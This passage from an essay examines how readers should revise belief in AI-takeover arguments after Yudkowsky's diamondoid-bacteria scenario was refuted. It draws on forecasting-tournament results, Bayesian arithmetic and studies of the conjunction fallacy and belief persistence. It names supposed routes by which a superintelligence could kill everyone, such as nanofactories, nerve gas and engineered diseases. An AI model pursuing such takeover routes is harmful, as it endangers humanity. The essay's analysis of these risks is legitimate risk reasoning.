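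Readers who accept titotal's findings are usually trusting a source too. But Moriarty's experience supports the findings about diamond, and other chemists can inspect the published simulations. So those findings are easier to trust than titotal's guesses about superintelligent laboratory work, which rest mainly on titotal's own judgement.

### What a forecasting tournament found

If people with good records on short-term questions agreed about long-term dangers, we could rely on them instead of on the people who invented the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has looked for such agreement. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate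 short-term predictions.

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

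The correlations between the participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the tournament provides no good reason to trust the worried forecasters more than the unworried ones, or the reverse.

That also limits what we can learn from Yudkowsky's record. His win over Christiano is a single short-term forecast, and the tournament suggests that we would learn little about his credence in catastrophe even from 38. The same caution applies to many of his misses. But the tournament's result doesn't excuse every failed prediction. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, and such questions may not separate good judges from bad ones very well. The diamondoid story is also more closely related to the capability argument than a typical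 short-term question is to extinction, because the story and the argument both depend on how much a superintelligence could do with matter.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four mathematical and language tests, and experts gave 24.6%. For one of the four, the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to a gold medal by July 2025 and experts gave 8.6%. Yudkowsky's 16% was better than either, although the questions weren't worded identically.

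But the same forecasters were too optimistic about machines that people have to build. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

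Yudkowsky's mistakes partly follow the same pattern, since he did well on protein folding and mathematics and badly on nanotechnology. This fits titotal's view that physical work is much harder to speed up than thinking. The pattern is only a hint, because two climate technologies are a small sample and their progress depends on money and government policy as well as engineering. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, which was about software, also went wrong. Still, readers have a reason to trust him less about what AI could quickly build than about how fast it will improve.

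### Counting one failure twice

A refuted scenario can lower a reader's credence because it is evidence about superintelligence and because it is evidence about the author. Both effects can be real, but it is easy to count the same failure twice. The first reader's example shows how. After the author has asserted the claim, there are three possibilities, because a reliable author would never have asserted it if it were false:

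True, reliable author: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
True, unreliable author: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03
False, unreliable author: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12

To take account of the error, she multiplies the first figure by 15% and the other two by 35%, which gives 0.021, 0.0105 and 0.042. The claim is true in the first two cases:

P(true | assertion and error) = (0.021 + 0.0105) / (0.021 + 0.0105 + 0.042) = 42.9%

This is the same answer as before. She might then notice that the error was about half as likely if the claim is true (18.5%) as if it is false (35%), and count it as separate evidence against the claim. If she multiplies her odds by that ratio again, her credence falls to 28.4%. But the ratio is about a half only because false claims come from unreliable authors in this example, and she has already allowed for that.

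Sometimes the failure is evidence of both kinds. An unreliable author who writes about what a superintelligence could build is more likely to be caught in an error if a superintelligence couldn't build much. Suppose this raises the chance of an error in the third case from 35% to 45%. The third figure becomes 0.054 and her credence falls to 36.8%. This is lower than 42.9% because she has included the extra evidence, and higher than 28.4% because she has counted it only once.

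People can make the same mistake without doing any arithmetic. A reader might lower her estimate once because other routes to takeover could share diamond's problems, again because Yudkowsky set his lower bound too high, and a third time because she no longer trusts him. All three reductions may come from one discovery, that placing atoms precisely is harder than he thought. Given what she already believed about him, she should compare how likely that discovery was if the capability argument is true with how likely it was if the argument is false, and then adjust her estimate once.

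The 1999 forecast and the diamondoid bacteria aren't independent mistakes either, because Yudkowsky relied on Drexler's ideas about molecular machines in both cases. One misplaced belief could explain both. Someone who trusted Yudkowsky less about nanotechnology after reading Garfinkel's post in 2022 had already made part of the adjustment that titotal's findings justified a year later. If her friends become less worried after reading titotal, she shouldn't lower her estimate again for each of them, because they are reacting to the same evidence.

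## How people misjudge vivid scenarios and their refutation

Few people work out a likelihood ratio when they hear a story about AI or learn that it was wrong. They judge it by how convincing it feels, and psychologists have measured several ways in which these judgments depart from the rules of probability. A detailed story can persuade people too much, and after a correction they may give up too little or too much of the belief. None of the experiments described here used a story about AI takeover, so applying them to the diamondoid bacteria scenario takes some guesswork.

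### Extra detail

The best-known experiment is about an imaginary woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her to 142 students as outspoken, very bright and, in her own student days, deeply concerned with social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer. It can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims A and B:

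P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also found it in forecasts, which are closer to takeover stories. In 1982 they asked students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the following year. The average answer was 2.2%. Other students estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%, although the first question already included those floods.

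Professional forecasters made the same error. At a congress in Istanbul, one group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group gave a 0.47% chance that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be broken off. That is more than three times as high, although the two events together had to be less likely than the break in relations alone.

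Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people naturally judge how likely an effect would be if its cause had already happened. That higher figure then raises their estimate that both will happen. Yudkowsky's listeners could easily do this. Nearly everyone would die if every human had lethal machines in their bloodstream, and a listener who is sure of that may be too confident that someone could build the machines.

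Yudkowsky knows this research and retells the Poland experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. He could point out that Tversky and Kahneman accept some uses of scenarios, including showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. His lower bound was one such use.

Their other warning about scenarios helps the capability argument. People who judge by stories tend to favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan has seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of working, while another outcome could come about in any of seven independent ways, each with a 9% chance. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the later ones that don't come from an experiment.) The two are almost equally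 probable:

Seven steps: 0.9^7 = 47.8%
Seven ways: 1 − 0.91^7 = 48.3%

The vivid diamondoid story probably feels much more likely than the general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to beat us. So the same person might give the story too much credence and the general claim too little.

Researchers have found that the size of the fallacy depends a good deal on how they ask the question. Tversky and Kahneman's error rate for Linda fell to 56% when they asked students which answer they would bet on, and to 36% among graduate students who had taken statistics courses and rated each answer on a scale. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found fewer errors when they paid people a little for correct answers, and fewer still when people could discuss the problem. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1994) adds that asking for numbers out of 100 reduces errors.

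Some critics suspect that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That can't be the whole explanation, because 57% still made the error when the first answer included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". But these corrections mostly help people who see both claims side by side. Someone listening to a talk about diamondoid bacteria usually hears only the story, like the students who read only about the earthquake.

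### Listing and imagining the possibilities

A more charitable interpretation of the flood result is that the students who read only about floods may have forgotten about earthquakes, making their 2.2% too low. A scenario can correct such an oversight as well as inflate an estimate.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. In one of their tests, people put the chance that a random American death had natural causes at 58%. Estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, made separately, added up to 73%. In their theory, each description calls to mind a certain amount of support, and people judge:

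judged probability = support for the claim / (support for the claim + support for the alternative)

Suppose a listener has 3 units of support for the claim that an AI could overpower us and 7 for the claim that it couldn't, so she puts the chance at 30%. A speaker then mentions nanotechnology and engineered diseases as well as "some other way", which reminds her of reasons she had overlooked. Her support for the first claim rises from 3 units to 5, so her estimate rises to 5/12, or about 42%. The new estimate is better only if the new reasons are good.

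Later experiments often failed to find this increase. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical cases made no difference, and that listing unusual ones made people think the whole category was less likely. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* suggests that people think about the listed cases instead of the ones they would have thought of anyway. In Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011), extra detail often lowered estimates across six studies, especially when the details were already easy to think of. They concluded that more complicated descriptions are harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

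So a speaker can't count on an example to make the danger seem greater. A newcomer might have thought of computer viruses or stolen weapons on her own. If the speaker mentions diamondoid bacteria, the newcomer may think only about those and conclude that the danger is smaller than she had supposed.

Imagining an event can change how likely it seems. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who pictured Carter winning thought it more likely than those who pictured Ford winning, although neither group had learned anything about the race. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a made-up disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Imagining catching it made students think they were more likely to get it when the symptoms were familiar, such as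 headaches and muscle pains, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

Both studies are decades old and dealt with familiar kinds of events, so they are only suggestive. But they give a reason to distrust a strong sense that a takeover story could or couldn't happen.

### Beliefs that survive a correction

People often keep relying on a story after they accept that it was false. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a storage closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers generally remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint or the gas when they explained the thick smoke or the explosions. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

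The effect has held up fairly well, though it is often small. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies covering more than 6,500 participants and found that corrections did not, on average, fully remove the influence of false information.

Similarly, a reader of titotal's post might agree that nobody knows how to build diamondoid machines but still picture a superintelligence as able to make whatever it wants in a few days. If that picture came from the diamondoid story, she has kept a belief after losing her reason for it. If her credence stays high, she hasn't necessarily made this mistake, because she may have had other reasons all along.

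Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the retracted cause when later reports gave evidence of another cause, arson. People seem to dislike gaps in an explanation, so someone may find it easier to let go of the sudden nanotechnology attack if they replace it with a slower takeover. But filling the gap isn't evidence for the slower takeover. The arson reports described new findings about the fire, whereas a new takeover story may be just another guess.

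### Weak arguments that backfire

People can also lose more confidence than they should. In 2011 Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported what they called the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a claim makes people believe it less. In an example from Brown University (2011), people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some first read that a bill in Congress would give buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who hadn't, even though others who saw only the sentence about the credit thought it favoured hybrid and electric cars.

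In another of their experiments, about a month before the 2010 congressional elections, 98 people read that elections to the House of Representatives were coming up (Scharfenberg, 2011, *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*). Some also read that a Republican candidate in Colorado had been endorsed by the state's largest newspaper. They were less willing than the others to bet that the Republicans would win the House, which the Republicans did win.

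ABC News (2011) reports five such experiments. The researchers think this happens because people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget the others. Readers who were thinking about Colorado gave less thought to voters' anger at the government, which could win the House even though one newspaper endorsement can't. In the same way, a person who hears an unconvincing story about nanotechnology may judge the risk of AI takeover by that story alone.

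Losing confidence after hearing a weak argument can also be reasonable. If you expect a speaker to give the best argument available, a poor one suggests there isn't a better one, as with the teacher's faint praise. A commenter on *weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* raised this objection to the 2011 paper, saying that people should consider why the speaker offered that piece of evidence. Fernbach and his colleagues had designed one of their experiments to test this explanation, and concluded that it didn't account for their results.

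Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found that this account explains the effect in at least one setting. (This Barnett is not the Mechanize critic.) In their game, two contestants argue about whether a set of sticks is long or short on average, and each chooses a stick to show the judge. A stick only slightly longer than average is weak evidence that the sticks are long, but when the contestant arguing for "long" showed one, some judges became less inclined to believe that they were. These were mainly the judges who expected contestants to begin with their strongest evidence, and for them it was a sensible response.

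Whether a weak story is evidence of a weak case therefore depends on where the story came from. If a friend half remembers the diamondoid story from a podcast and tells it badly, the poor telling is almost no evidence that the case for AI catastrophe is weak. A listener who becomes less worried after hearing it has made the mistake that Fernbach and his colleagues described.

Another possible explanation in the same discussion is that people may hold a belief on intuition until somebody gives them a weak reason for it, then look for a better reason and not find one. The resulting doubt would be an improvement if they had no good reason, but it could mislead someone who had forgotten a good argument.

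### Torres and the absurd illustration

Émile Torres's reaction to the diamondoid bacteria idea shows how an illustration can discredit the conclusion it was meant to support. According to titotal, Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" and gave it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. titotal had not yet published anything about the chemistry, so Torres wasn't relying on those findings.

Torres gave a fuller argument in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023), quoting Yudkowsky's bacteria scenario and two others. In one, from Nick Bostrom, hidden nanofactories suddenly produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots all over the world. In the other, also Yudkowsky's, a harmless-looking cold changes people's brains so that a certain musical tone makes them suggestible. Torres asked whether any of this made sense or sounded like "utter madness", and concluded that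 nobody had given a plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone.

The lack of a plausible account is a fair point against people who offered these stories as proof. The fact that a story sounds mad is much weaker evidence against it. Suppose 50% of the technologies that will eventually work would sound ridiculous to us now, as would 80% of those that will never work. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. Someone with 20% credence in diamondoid bacteria should therefore lower it to about 14% because they sound ridiculous. Her credence in the capability argument should fall by less, unless she believed it only because of the bacteria.

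Torres anticipated a similar reply, that we should expect a superintelligence's technology to look like magic to us, just as aeroplanes and brain surgery would to a Neanderthal. Torres answered that once we allow magic, anything could happen, including the AI failing to destroy us. That is a good answer to anyone who argues only that superintelligence would be incomprehensible, but it doesn't answer the comparison with chess, which doesn't rely on magic.

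Torres later accepted something close to the capability argument. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (October 2025), a hostile article about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres agreed with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default. Torres gave the general reason that if a system could outmanoeuvre us in every important way and solve problems too complex for us to understand, we shouldn't expect to last long, just as ant colonies don't last when people want to build a road. But Torres didn't think anyone was close to building such a superintelligence.

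The later article doesn't describe a more plausible way to kill everyone or explain what had changed since 2023. Torres may well still find the bacteria scenario ridiculous. One person's change of mind is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it shows that someone can reject every scenario they are given and later accept the conclusion for a different reason.

### Remembering where you started

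A reader can guard against most of these errors by recalling what her credence was before she heard the scenario and how far the scenario moved it. In odds, her credence now is the product of where she started, what the scenario added and what everything else has added since:

odds now = starting odds × scenario's factor × factor for other evidence

If the scenario fails, she should divide by its factor and keep the rest. Suppose she began at 20%, and the diamondoid story raised her to 35%. Other arguments later brought her to 50%:

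Scenario's factor: (0.35 / 0.65) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 2.15
Odds without it: 1 / 2.15 = 0.46, or about 32%

She doesn't return to 20%, because she still has the other arguments. If the story had never changed her estimate, its factor would be 1 and she would stay at 50%, even if the story now sounds silly. This calculation assumes that the other arguments didn't depend on the story. If she accepted one of them only because she already believed in nanofactories, she should give that argument less weight too.

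She may still have reason to lower her estimate further if the refutation also counts against other routes to catastrophe or against Yudkowsky's reliability, or if conservation of expected evidence requires it. But she should be able to name the reason, and "it sounded ridiculous" isn't enough.

Her memory is the weakest part of this method. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Similarly, a reader who has just learned that diamondoid machines are implausible may sincerely remember never believing in them, even if she did. Old messages and forum comments, if she has any, are better evidence of what she believed.
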